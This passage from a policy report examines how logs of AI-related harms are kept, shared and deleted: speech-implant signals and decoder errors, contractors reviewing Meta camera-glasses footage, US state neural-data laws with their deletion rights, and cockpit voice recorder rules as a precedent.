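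The regulation also requires the user of the data to tell the access body if the analysis reveals something significant about the health of one of those patients. The access body then informs the organisation that supplied the records, which can contact the patient or the patient's doctor, as national law allows.

The model is poorly suited to investigating a single injury. The investigator could not look up the patient by name or export the day 9 conversation to show a court. The process is also slow, because the access body has three months to decide on a complete application and the hospital then has up to three months to supply the data. Someone who applied on day 75 might not see the data until about day 257, but under a six-month rule the hospital would have deleted the day 9 session around day 190.

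It is also unclear which chats the system will include. Hospitals must supply data, and the regulation also covers makers of wellness apps. A general assistant that people ask about their health may fall outside the regulation, just as it falls outside the AI Act's logging duty. Nobody can test these limits yet, because most of the rules on secondary use do not apply until March 2029, according to Chambers and Partners' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted*.

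### Who could read the day 9 chat

For an American user, different people can access the evidence in the two versions of the dosage example. The table applies only if the record still exists.

| Who wants to see it | Assistant run by a hospital | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| The patient | The chat, if it is part of the medical record or the hospital used it in decisions; no right to the access log | The chat history and saved memories, plus an export |
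| The hospital's safety team | The parts of both logs that the investigation needs | Whatever the patient shows them or authorises the company to send |
| The company that supplies the assistant | What its contract with the hospital allows | Its own full log, within its terms and consumer law |
| The FDA | Relevant parts from the hospital, if the assistant is a regulated device | The maker's report if the assistant is a device; otherwise mainly what the user sends |
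| A lawyer suing over the injury | The patient's copy, or records from a court order or a subpoena with HIPAA's safeguards | The user's copy, or records from the company through the court, without HIPAA's safeguards |

The hospital can respond much faster if it also treats the injury. Its staff can connect the patient to the chats on day 34 and freeze the records that afternoon, in time to save the day 9 session even under a 30-day deletion rule. The company behind a consumer app doesn't treat the patient and may not hear about the injury until day 75.

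OpenAI keeps a consumer's ordinary chats until the consumer deletes them, so the day 9 conversation may still be in the chat history on day 75, when a hospital with a 30-day rule would have deleted its copy. The consumer could compare the dose in that conversation with the dose in the assistant's memory. If the conversation has the right figure and the memory has the wrong one, the fault probably arose when the assistant saved the note. The consumer would need the company's internal log to find out whether the model or the surrounding code made the mistake.

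## What speech implants and camera glasses record

Some people depend on AI devices to speak or to find out what is in front of them. A speech implant records activity in the user's brain, and camera glasses record whatever the wearer faces, including other people. Both devices can make harmful mistakes, and investigating those mistakes may require records even more private than a medical chat.

### How an implant turns brain signals into words

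A speech implant helps people who know what they want to say but cannot move the muscles to say it. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a man known as T15, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Over nearly two years he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences. The system works in five steps:

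1. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. The electrodes measure electrical activity 30,000 times a second.
2. A computer reduces the signal from each electrode to two numbers every 20 milliseconds: how often nearby neurons fired, and how strong the activity was.
3. A neural network, the decoder, turns these numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of English.
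4. A language model finds the likeliest sentences those sounds could form, from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. When T15 finishes speaking, a larger language model helps choose among the candidates.
5. The chosen sentence appears on a screen. T15 can correct it, rate its accuracy, and have a synthetic copy of his old voice read it aloud.

*A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface* (Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues, 2026) reports that he has used the system for up to 19 hours a day, including for his full-time job and to talk with his young child. A log of its output is therefore close to a transcript of everything he says.

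When T15 read prompted sentences from a screen, the newest decoder got 99.2% of the words right. In daily life, 53% of his sentences were right immediately, he corrected another 13%, and he rated 26% as mostly correct. The remaining 8% or so were wrong. Listeners may not notice the errors, because the language model produces fluent text even when it is mistaken. For example, T15 rated the decoded sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct.

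*From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models can mask weak brain signals and favour common phrases. This is a particular problem for unusual names, passwords and jokes.

### A sentence the user denies

Suppose a doctor asks an implant user about a new drug, and the device says "I want to stop the treatment." A week later, the user insists that he tried to say "start." The two words begin with the same sounds, so the device could plausibly have confused them.

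The system chooses a word by combining how well the word fits the brain signals with the probability the language model gives it in context. T15's system also gives the language model his recent sentences, according to a supplement by Card and colleagues. An earlier conversation about side effects could therefore make "stop" more likely. The table uses invented figures and simply multiplies the two probabilities.

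| What happened | Fit with brain signals | Language model's preference | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tried to say "stop" | start 10%, stop 90% | start 50%, stop 50% | stop, 90% |
| The user tried to say "start" and the decoder misread the signals | start 10%, stop 90% | start 50%, stop 50% | stop, 90% |
| The user tried to say "start" and the language model outweighed the decoder | start 60%, stop 40% | start 20%, stop 80% | stop, 73% |

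The doctor hears the same sentence in all three cases, so the output alone doesn't show whether the user, the decoder or the language model was responsible. A list of the candidate words with their scores would reveal the language model's error, because the decoder had scored "start" highest. But the scores would be the same whether the user said "stop" or the decoder misread him.

Investigators need the raw signals and the exact version of the decoder to tell those two cases apart. They could run the signals through other versions, or compare them with signals from times when the user confirmed that he had said "start" or "stop". Even then they would get only a probability, because nobody can hear what the user was trying to say. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as shared control, in which the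 predictive software shapes the output in ways the user cannot govern.

| Record | What it helps to establish | What it reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signals | Whether another decoder would have chosen a different word | Possibly unspoken thoughts |
| Decoder version and settings | Whether an update or a setting caused the error | Almost nothing |
| Candidate words and scores | Whether the language model outweighed the decoder | Sentences the user may never have meant to say |
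| Final output, corrections and rating | What listeners heard and whether the user accepted it | Everything the user says through the device |

The decoder version is the least private of these records, but it takes effort to preserve. T15's decoder keeps training in the background on his new sentences, so it can change during a single day. The supplement also lists nearly 30 updates to the wider system, including a fix for a major bug in the background training and a filter for bad words, which could itself alter a sentence.

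Raw signals are private, and they also take up a lot of storage. At two bytes per measurement, 256 electrodes produce about 55 gigabytes an hour, or roughly 210 terabytes over 3,800 hours. The numbers from step 2 take up about 1/150 of the space, and investigators could still use them to rerun the decoder. The nearly two million words T15 produced would fit in about 10 megabytes.

The user's rating may be the best evidence of intent, because he gives it seconds after the sentence. If he had marked "I want to stop the treatment" as correct, his later denial would be less convincing. T15 says he turns the rating feature off three or four times a week, sometimes because he needs to talk quickly in an emergency. He estimates that this affects less than 1% of his sentences, but a mistake in an emergency could matter more than most others.

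### Whether an implant can pick up private thoughts

The user may also have thought "stop" without trying to say it. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of inner speech in four people with implants, including T15. Three had ALS and one had had a stroke. Imagining a word produced a pattern of brain activity similar to that of trying to say it, but weaker.

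Three of the participants then imagined saying whole sentences shown on a screen while the system decoded them in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rate was 14% to 33%. Two participants also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the error rate was 26% to 54%. Users may prefer imagining speech because trying to speak tires them.

These participants were imagining sentences on purpose. Whether the system can pick up unprompted inner speech matters more for privacy. In one test, two participants counted coloured shapes in a grid without being told how. The researchers ran the recorded signals through a decoder limited to number words, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on.

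In another test, the researchers asked the same two people to think about things such as a favourite film quote. The decoder produced an average of 22 words for T15, compared with 6 when he tried to clear his mind. For the other participant, the averages were 9 and 5. Most of the text was gibberish, and Kunz and colleagues withheld it, partly to protect the participants' mental privacy.

The researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought, but a decoder trained only on attempted speech still decoded inner speech better than chance. A device can therefore pick up some inner speech even if nobody designed it to. Saved recordings may also reveal more as decoders improve.

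*BrainWhisperer* (2026), which presents a newer decoder, argues that decoding requires the user's cooperation and that users can disrupt it by counting in their heads. The counting test is a reason to be cautious about that defence, although its participants had cooperated in training the decoder.

### Two safeguards that act before the text log

Kunz and colleagues tested two ways to stop a device from speaking the user's thoughts. In the first, they trained the decoder on both attempted and inner speech, labelling all the inner speech as silence. The decoder can distinguish the two because brain activity differs depending on whether a person intends to move the muscles of speech. On recorded data, the retrained decoder remained about as accurate on attempted speech and effectively stopped responding to inner speech. The researchers had not yet tested it in real time.

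The other was a mental password. The system showed no text unless the user first imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which people rarely think by accident. One participant tried this in 80 trials, half of them with the password, and the system responded correctly in 79 (98.75%). Password detection was much more reliable than the decoding that followed, which got 43% of the words wrong.

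With one error in 80 trials, the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 7%. T15 produces about 400 sentences on a typical day. Over that many sentences, the lock would fail about five times a day at the observed rate of 1.25%, and nearly 30 times at 7%. Some failures would expose a thought, and others would leave the user unable to speak.

Both safeguards act before the system releases any text, so a log of the output would never contain the suppressed words. Nobody could steal them from that log, demand them from it in court or read them there by mistake. Redaction is weaker in this respect because it can come after the words are stored, as it did in the copyright case, where OpenAI redacted copies of chats it already held.

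But neither safeguard stops the electrodes from measuring brain activity. To detect the password, the system even has to decode inner speech continuously. If it also saves the raw signals, someone could later run them through a decoder without the safeguard. Kunz and colleagues decoded the film-quote test from recordings in this way. To keep thoughts out of every log, the device would also have to discard the raw signals and the intermediate text while it is locked.

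T15 has a stronger option, a privacy mode in which the implant keeps working but saves nothing, so Card and colleagues could not analyse the periods when it was on. If the disputed sentence about the treatment was produced in this mode, the only evidence of it would be the user's and the doctor's memories. The user accepted the risk of having no record by switching the mode on, but a relative or doctor who acted on the sentence had not agreed to it.

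Processing signals on the device also helps, because the signals don't have to go to a company's servers. T15's system already runs on computers in his home, and *BrainWhisperer* describes a decoder light enough to run locally. Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend local processing where feasible, along with less continuous recording, auditable logs and limits on data retention.

They also propose keeping the evidence from the brain separate from the language model's contribution. For each sentence, a log could then hold a score for each of the two without the raw signals. Those scores would show when the language model had outweighed the decoder, but not when the decoder had misread the user.

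Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, argue that the ethics of a speech implant depend on whether it decodes words the user intends to communicate. The same distinction is useful for logs. A stored sentence that the user meant to say resembles a chat message, while raw signals can mix intended speech with private thought. (The next section covers the laws on brain data.)

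### The contractors who watched footage from Meta's glasses

Sankaran and Chiong compare speech implants to the Kodak, the portable camera that helped prompt Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis to write "The Right to Privacy" in 1890. The photographer decided whether to take and share a picture, and the person in it had no say. Camera glasses raise the same problem, and they may also send the picture to a company.

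Meta's Ray-Ban glasses can take photos and videos, answer spoken questions about what the wearer sees, and describe the surroundings. Blind people use them to read labels and mail. Sighted volunteers from the service Be My Eyes can also look through the camera and help.

TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses* reports that the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation on 27 February 2026 into who else sees the footage. The reporters interviewed more than 30 employees of Sama, a company in Nairobi that labelled images and videos to train Meta's AI. Workers described clips of people using the toilet and having sex, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Annotators in Kenya Describe How They Review Sensitive Data*. Some footage showed bank details. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said, as quoted in Fortune (2026).

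Meta said people may review users' interactions with its AI, but Kanchwala (2026) notes that the company did not directly address how such footage reached the workers. Less than two months after the investigation, Meta ended its contract with Sama, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026).

Changing contractors does not necessarily reduce the number of people who view the recordings. In August, Gizchina's *Ray-Ban Meta Glasses Have a SERIOUS Privacy Problem You Should Know About* (2026) cited a Guardian investigation and still warned that contractors could review images sent to Meta AI.

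The Decoder expected that Europe's privacy regulators might step in. In the United States, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an inquiry on 29 October into allegations that the glasses capture sensitive images without consent and that Meta trains AI on those images, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. Slashdot's *Two US Senators Raise Privacy Concerns About Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'* (2026) reports that they asked for answers before Thanksgiving, including on whether Meta had tested the product's safety. The two senators cannot themselves fine a company or order it to delete footage.

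Meta is also facing a lawsuit over the footage. The plaintiffs have amended their complaint to include bystanders, Fortune (2026) reported in September.

### Why consent does not work for bystanders

A bystander cannot consent to a recording they don't know about. In August, CBS News' *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses* reported on a woman who said "I had no say" after someone secretly filmed her. The glasses have a light that shows when they are recording, but some owners have disabled it. *Meta addresses LED tampering on its AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta says its second-generation glasses will not record if someone tampers with the light.

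A working light on camera glasses shows bystanders that they are being filmed but doesn't let them refuse. They can't tell from the light that a contractor may watch the clip or that Meta may train AI on it. Someone who sees the light on a bus can only look away or get off. A blind bystander won't see it, and a child may not understand it.

The wearer cannot consent on a bystander's behalf and cannot practically ask everyone in a busy street. Meta could let people register their faces so that the glasses blur them, but the glasses would then have to scan every face to find the people who had registered.

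Bystanders also have trouble using their rights afterwards. Chat users can log in and look for a conversation, but bystanders would need to know who had filmed them and when to request a copy or deletion of the footage. Meta would also need a way to find them in it.

### Why a dependent wearer cannot easily refuse

According to The Decoder, under Meta's terms the company stores voice recordings for product improvement only if the wearer agrees. But the AI assistant has to process speech, images and sometimes video to work. Wearers cannot turn this processing off, and Meta can share the data with third parties. A sighted owner who dislikes these terms can put the glasses away and still read the label on a bottle, but a blind owner may then have to wait for someone to help.

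Blind wearers may need help most where a camera is most intrusive, such as at a bathroom cabinet or a desk covered in bank letters. They also cannot easily check what else is in the frame, so they could send a picture without knowing that a mirror in it shows someone undressing.

Switching off a speech implant can likewise leave a person without a voice. T15's privacy mode shows that a user who depends on a device can refuse storage without giving it up. Meta could offer a similar mode that uses an image to answer the wearer's question and then deletes it, with no human review and no use in training. Blind wearers who choose this mode should not get worse descriptions. The choice would still be the wearer's, but the mode would also protect bystanders, because no footage of them would be kept.

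### What filtering does to an investigation

Suppose a blind wearer asks the glasses to read a medicine label, and the assistant says 50 milligrams when the label reads 5. An investigator would want the image, the text the software extracted from it, and the spoken answer. If the extracted text reads 5, the assistant made the mistake when composing the answer. If it reads 50, the software misread the label, and the image would show whether glare or a thumb had covered part of the label.

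The glasses could crop the bathroom image to the label and delete the rest before sending or storing anything. A contractor who opened the file would then see only the label and perhaps the wearer's fingers. But if there were two bottles and the software cropped to the wrong one, the stored image would show a correctly read label, with no sign that it was the wrong bottle. A note that the camera had detected two labels would leave a clue to the mistake without keeping an image of the room.

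The right filter depends on the kind of harm. If the assistant tells a blind wearer that a road is clear and a car hits them, blurring the faces of passers-by would barely hinder the investigation, but cropping the edge of the picture could remove the car. As with chat logs, the company has to choose what to delete before it knows what investigators will need.

If a speech implant user tries to call for help and the decoder mistakes the attempt for inner speech, the device stays silent and the text log is empty. For suppressed speech, the device could record only the time and the decoder's confidence, which would keep the user's thoughts out of the log. An investigator could then see that the silence may have been a fault.

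A system could also use the user's ratings to choose which raw signals to keep. If T15's system kept them only for the 8% of sentences he rated as incorrect, it would store signals for about 14,000 sentences instead of 183,060. This would preserve the signals for errors he noticed at once, but not for a sentence he accepted or left unrated and then disputed a week later.

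## Laws on neural data

Neural data is information produced by measuring a person's nervous system, such as the raw signals from a speech implant. Several governments now explicitly protect this data by law, often with a right to have it deleted. After a failure like the disputed "stop" and "start", that right can conflict with an investigation that depends on the signals.

### Neurorights and the case against them

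Neurorights are proposed human rights that would protect people's brains and minds from the misuse of neurotechnology, meaning devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. In 2017 the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed four: cognitive liberty (the freedom to use or refuse such devices), mental privacy, mental integrity, and psychological continuity, which protects a person's sense of identity. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues published a similar call in *Nature* the same year. Yuste later helped start the Neurorights Foundation, which has promoted new laws in several countries.

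Critics reply that existing law already provides the needed protection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects both privacy and freedom of thought. The GDPR applies to brain recordings whenever they can be linked to a person and gives extra protection to those that reveal health information. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz has argued that a growing list of new rights could devalue the old ones.

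Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, adds that brain data may be the wrong thing to regulate. A person's heart rate, breathing or browsing history can reveal as much about their feelings as a brain recording. A law that covers only brain recordings doesn't protect the same information when a company gets it another way.

The best reply is that people have less control over what their neural data reveals. The Colorado General Assembly found in *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) that users of neurotechnology cannot choose which neural information they disclose and are unlikely to know how much of it others can decode now or in the future. Experiments by Kunz and colleagues support this, since a decoder trained only on attempted speech still picked up some inner speech. People who type to a chatbot at least choose their words. The argument is therefore much stronger for raw neural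 signals than for sentences an implant user meant to say.

### Chile's ruling against Emotiv

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain data in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity. It also requires legislators to give special protection to brain activity and information from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, brought the first major case under it. He had bought an Insight, a headset from the American company Emotiv that measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. His free licence let him record his brain data but not export it, and the recordings stayed in Emotiv's cloud. Emotiv's terms let it keep data for scientific and historical research even after a customer closed the account. Girardi argued that this exposed him to hacking, resale and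 re-identification. Emotiv answered that he had accepted the terms and that it de-identified the data it used for research.

An appeals court in Santiago sided with Emotiv, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in August 2023. It held that customers who accept a product's terms have not agreed to take part in research. Chilean law requires separate, informed consent for that, even when the data is de-identified. The court also held that the health authority should have assessed the headset before Emotiv sold it in Chile. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored about Girardi's use of the device.

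Girardi might have won without the amendment, because the court relied partly on a 2006 statute about research on human beings, and Chile's constitution already protected privacy and personal data. Supporters of neurorights nevertheless treat the ruling as proof that these rights work.

Nobody had been hurt, so the deletion destroyed no evidence of harm. In another case, the same order could. Suppose a headset sold to warn of seizures misses one. If the customer then won an order to delete the recording, it would disappear from the company's servers, and a customer who could not export it would have no copy either.

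### How American states define neural data

Colorado's law, in force since August 2024, covers measurements of both the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves in the rest of the body). But it protects neural data as a type of "biological data", a category limited to data that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". Companies rarely use brain recordings to identify people, so Victory doubts that the law covers many cases.

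A court could also read the definition of biological data to cover neural data that does not meet the condition about identification. The definition ends by including neural data, without repeating that condition. The legislature, in its declaration, also listed neural data separately among the things it meant to protect.

California's law has applied since January 2025 and covers data from the central and peripheral nervous systems. It excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information", such as a guess about someone's stress from their typing. According to *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025), the extra protection for sensitive data applies only when a business uses the data to infer characteristics about a person. A company that turns an implant's signals into speech may therefore have only the ordinary duties, but it has stricter ones if it also estimates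 the user's mood.

The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) added "neurotechnology data" to a law on genetic privacy. The bill excludes the physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate. The legislature kept the old definition of a regulated "entity", so the law's duties apply only to organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. Read literally, the law could apply to a hospital with a genetics laboratory but not to a company that sells only headsets. Victory suspects that legislators carried the definition over by accident.

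Connecticut's law, which took effect in July 2026, covers only data from the central nervous system, so it excludes data from devices that read the nerves and muscles of the face or wrist. A brain implant and sensors on the jaw could produce the same sentence for their users, but only the implant's recording would be neural data in Connecticut.

From January 2027, Delaware will also require companies to get consent before processing neural data. Its governor signed the bill on 2 September 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation* calls another change the most consequential: inferences will count as sensitive when a company uses them to reveal a sensitive category, such as a health condition. This partly answers Victory's objection, because it protects some secrets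 regardless of how a company learned them.

Most state laws on neural data cover only data from the nervous system, partly for political reasons. *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, a briefing by the Neurorights Foundation, advises legislators to leave out data inferred from other body sensors. It reports nearly unanimous support for protecting neural data but strong opposition to going further, partly because each kind of sensor data involves its own corporate interests. The foundation also considers such inferred data much less sensitive than neural data. The American Medical Association took a similar position in June 2025.

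More definitions of neural data are likely. The law firm Cooley (2026) counted nine new bills on neural data in six states in the first six weeks of 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026) found that legislators disagreed on whether neural data is health data, biometric data, consumer data or something new.

### The ten-day rule that Vermont dropped

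Vermont considered the strictest deletion rule. As introduced, the Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026) would have required companies to destroy all of a person's neural data from a brain-computer interface within 10 days of receiving written notice that the person had withdrawn consent. The deletion section had no exception for investigations, lawsuits or faulty devices.

Suppose the implant outputs "I want to stop the treatment" on 1 March, the user denies it on 8 March, and he withdraws his consent on 10 March. The company would have had to destroy the signals by 20 March. If the doctor asked for an explanation on 30 March, nobody could check whether the decoder had confused the two words. The draft also required the company to notify everyone it had shared the data with of the withdrawal, but it did not expressly require them to destroy their copies, so an investigator who had asked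 for the data early might still have a copy.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), in the version that became law on 18 May 2026, has no deletion rule. It recognises six rights, including mental and neural data privacy and freedom of thought, but it doesn't define its terms or create any duties for companies. One of the six is a right to "change an individual's decision regarding neurotechnology", which presumably means a right to change one's own decision. A state advisory council must propose definitions and further protections by 15 January 2027.

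The binding rules are in a separate privacy law, the Vermont General Assembly's *S.71* (2025), which the governor signed in June 2026. It takes effect in January 2028. Like Connecticut's law, it covers only data from the central nervous system. A company needs consent to process neural data, and the processing must also be reasonably necessary for the purpose for which the company collected it. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the necessity requirement allows a company to train its own AI models on the data to improve the same product.

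Under this law, a company has 45 days to answer a deletion request and can extend this by another 45 days. If the user withdraws consent, the company must stop processing the data within 15 days. The law's definition of processing includes storage, so a withdrawal may in effect require deletion. In the example, the company would then have to delete the signals by 25 March, still before the doctor asks. Unlike the ten-day rule, the law has exceptions that could let the company keep the signals.

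HB 5179, an Illinois bill that Cooley describes, would have set the limit at 30 days and required the company to tell anyone who had received the data to delete it too. It exempted licensed health professionals who use a neural device for a medical purpose.

### Congress and UNESCO

No federal statute deals specifically with neural data. In September 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey proposed the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies use neural data and to recommend rules. The study would also cover other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements. The bill would not itself give users a right to deletion.

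The proposed SECURE Data Act, a general federal privacy bill, could matter more. EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) warns that it would prevent states from enacting stronger protections. If Congress passed it, the effect on neural data would depend on how far it replaced state definitions and deletion rights.

UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It is broader than most of the American laws because it covers both neural data and other data that allow inferences about a person's mental state. But it is not binding, so implant users and investigators cannot use it to force a company to delete or keep a log.

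### An implant's log under each law

The table applies these laws to the disputed sentence, assuming that the company is large enough to be covered and that no medical exemption applies. The decoded text probably counts as neural data because the device generates it by measuring brain activity, even though a language model helps choose the words. Mood is harder to classify because a device could infer it from brain signals or from something else, such as the user's pulse.

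| Law | Raw signals | Decoded text | Inferred mood | Can the user have it deleted? | Grounds for keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if it comes from brain activity | Yes, if a court orders it | The Emotiv ruling created none |
| Colorado | Covered, unless courts require use for identification | Same | Same, if it comes from the signals | Yes | Legal claims, repair of technical errors |
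| California | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if it comes from the signals | Yes | Legal claims, repair of technical errors |
| Montana | Covered if the company also handles genetic data | Probably, on the same condition | Same, if it comes from the signals | Yes | Clinical research with consent |
| Connecticut | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if it comes from the signals | Yes | Legal claims, recalls, repair of technical errors |
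| Delaware, from 2027 | Covered | Probably covered | Covered at least if it reveals a health condition | Yes | Legal claims, recalls, repair of technical errors |
| Vermont, from 2028 | Covered | Probably covered | Covered if it comes from the signals | Yes | Legal claims, recalls, repair of technical errors |

None of these laws has a specific exception for AI safety investigations. Under Vermont's general exceptions, a company may keep data for internal use to find and repair errors that "impair existing or intended functionality", such as a decoder confusing "stop" with "start". It may also keep data to investigate or defend legal claims, or to comply with an official inquiry. The company must show that keeping the data is necessary and proportionate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) describes these exceptions as consistent with those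 in other states' general privacy laws.

The exception for technical errors favours the company because it covers only internal use. The company could study the signals itself but could not rely on the exception to share them with the user's doctor or an independent engineer. Those outsiders would need the user's consent, a legal claim, an official inquiry or an approved research project. The exceptions also allow a company to keep the data but do not require it to. Unless a legal hold applied, the company could grant the deletion request and erase signals showing that its decoder was at fault.

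One problem with Montana's law is that its amended sections, which give users a way to delete their data, contain no exception for legal claims or faulty devices. They do waive the deletion right for people who have given written consent to a clinical trial.

These state laws will rarely govern a speech implant's log. Most exempt patient data under HIPAA, and the Colorado and Montana legislatures both noted that the law typically regulates implants as medical tools. Under Montana Code Annotated's *30-23-103. Exceptions* (2025), the exemption applies only if the hospital or vendor obtains separate consent and lets patients view and delete their neural data. A Montana hospital could therefore have to offer a deletion right that HIPAA doesn't give.

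Vermont also exempts data from federally regulated research, which matters because speech implants are still experimental. T15, for example, uses his implant in a clinical trial. Under FDA policy, data collected before a participant withdraws stays in the trial's records. A participant who disputed a sentence produced by the implant might therefore be unable to delete the data behind it, while the owner of a consumer headset could delete theirs with one request.

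A company that sold implants outside the medical system might also be too small for these laws to cover. Vermont's threshold for sensitive data is 3,000 consumers a year, far more than the number of people with speech implants. Connecticut's law is the exception, because it applies to any business that controls sensitive data, however few customers it has.

### Whether deletion should wait for the investigation

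The main argument for delaying deletion is that other people may need the evidence. The doctor who stopped the treatment could face a complaint for following a false instruction from the device. The same decoder may also be making the same mistake for other users. Deleted signals can't be restored, but if the company waits, the user can still delete them later.

The person asking for deletion may also have something to hide. Vermont's law lets a guardian exercise the rights of someone under guardianship. A guardian who had wanted the treatment to end and had told the doctor to trust the device could request the deletion of signals that might show the patient had said "start".

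A speech implant could produce a deletion request by mistake. Someone who speaks only through the device may have to use it to withdraw consent, and the decoder could turn "don't delete my recordings" into "delete my recordings." The company should confirm the request in another way, such as an eye-tracking screen, before it deletes anything.

One reason to delete the signals immediately is that they may contain private thoughts, and a data breach during the investigation would be as irreversible as deletion. For someone who would lose their voice without the implant, deletion may also be the only practical way to withdraw consent.

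Companies could also abuse a right to delay deletion. Emotiv kept customers' recordings for research after they closed their accounts, and another company could keep recordings for "safety". Sidhu and colleagues list deciding when an incident ends as an unsolved problem, so a company that decides for itself could leave one open for years. Users who expected this might turn on a privacy mode more often, and investigators would then have no record.

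On balance, the company should delay deletion when someone else has a real stake in the evidence, but only for the part of the log that bears on the incident. At the recording rate of T15's implant, the ten minutes around the disputed sentence take up about 9 gigabytes. Investigators would also want examples for comparison, and fifty ten-second clips in which the user confirmed saying "start" or "stop" would add about 8 gigabytes. Together these recordings are less than 0.01% of the signals from all of T15's home use, and the company could delete everything else immediately.

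A written report with the date of the failure should be enough to delay the deletion of neural data, but the company should not decide when the delay ends. A law could limit the delay to 90 days, for example, and require a regulator or court to approve any extension. It could also bar the company from training its models on the preserved signals, so that it would not benefit commercially from keeping an incident open.

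If the user was the only person harmed and the company can test the decoder for other users without his signals, the argument for delaying deletion is much weaker. By having the signals deleted, he would mainly be giving up evidence for his own claim. The company should tell him this before it deletes them and offer him a copy that he can keep or destroy.

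## Cockpit voice recorders as a precedent

Airliners have carried cockpit voice recorders since the 1960s. They capture everything pilots say at work, including small talk, so that investigators can find out why a flight went wrong. Pilots get some privacy in return, because the recorder soon erases old audio and the law limits who may listen to the rest.

### How the loop works

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) describes the device. A microphone above the pilots picks up their conversation, radio calls, alarms and the clicks of switches. Investigators can work out engine speed from the background noise and look for signs of fatigue or overload in how the crew talk.

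The recorder starts when the aircraft is powered up. Once its memory is full, it records over the oldest sound, so a two-hour recorder holds the latest two hours. A catastrophic crash cuts the power, which stops the recorder and preserves the sound from before the crash. After a milder accident, the aircraft lands with its power on, and someone has to stop the recorder by hand, usually by pulling a circuit breaker. Otherwise the recorder keeps running while the aircraft is parked and eventually records over the emergency.

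Federal rules require an airline to keep the recording for at least 60 days after a serious event, and longer if the FAA or the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asks. The NTSB investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines.

The FAA expects about 28,000 aircraft to carry recorders over the next three years, but it receives recorder data in only about 75 investigations a year, so nearly all recordings of what pilots say are erased without anyone listening to them.

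### Who may listen

The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1114* bars the NTSB from publishing any part of the audio but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. A small group, usually including the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, listens to the recording and prepares the transcript. Under the NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019), employees who release information without permission face discipline.

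The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1154* lets litigants obtain cockpit audio only if a judge reviews it privately and decides that they need it for a fair trial because the available transcript is not enough. The judge must then restrict the recording to that case and to people who need it, and seal it if it becomes evidence. The NTSB's reports are not admissible in suits for damages.

A similar rule for chat logs would have prevented the judge in the Tumbler Ridge case from releasing the shooter's conversations to the public.

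Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international standard for accident investigations. It states that the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Countries must keep cockpit audio from the public. They may use recordings for purposes other than the investigation, such as a prosecution, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to current and future investigations. Countries can opt out of parts of the standard by notifying the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that maintains it.

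In 2026 people found a way around the American ban on publishing cockpit audio. The NTSB had released images of sound spectra, which show the pitch and loudness of cockpit sounds over time. The NTSB's *Docket Status* acknowledges that people used these images to approximately reconstruct the audio, including audio from the 2025 crash of UPS flight 2976. The NTSB took all its public investigation files offline. It later restored most of them, but 41 were still under review in late May, according to NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026).

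The NTSB obeyed the law as people understood it when it published those images. A company that releases redacted chats or processed brain signals takes the same risk, because better software may later recover what the company removed.

### The recording lost after Alaska Airlines flight 1282

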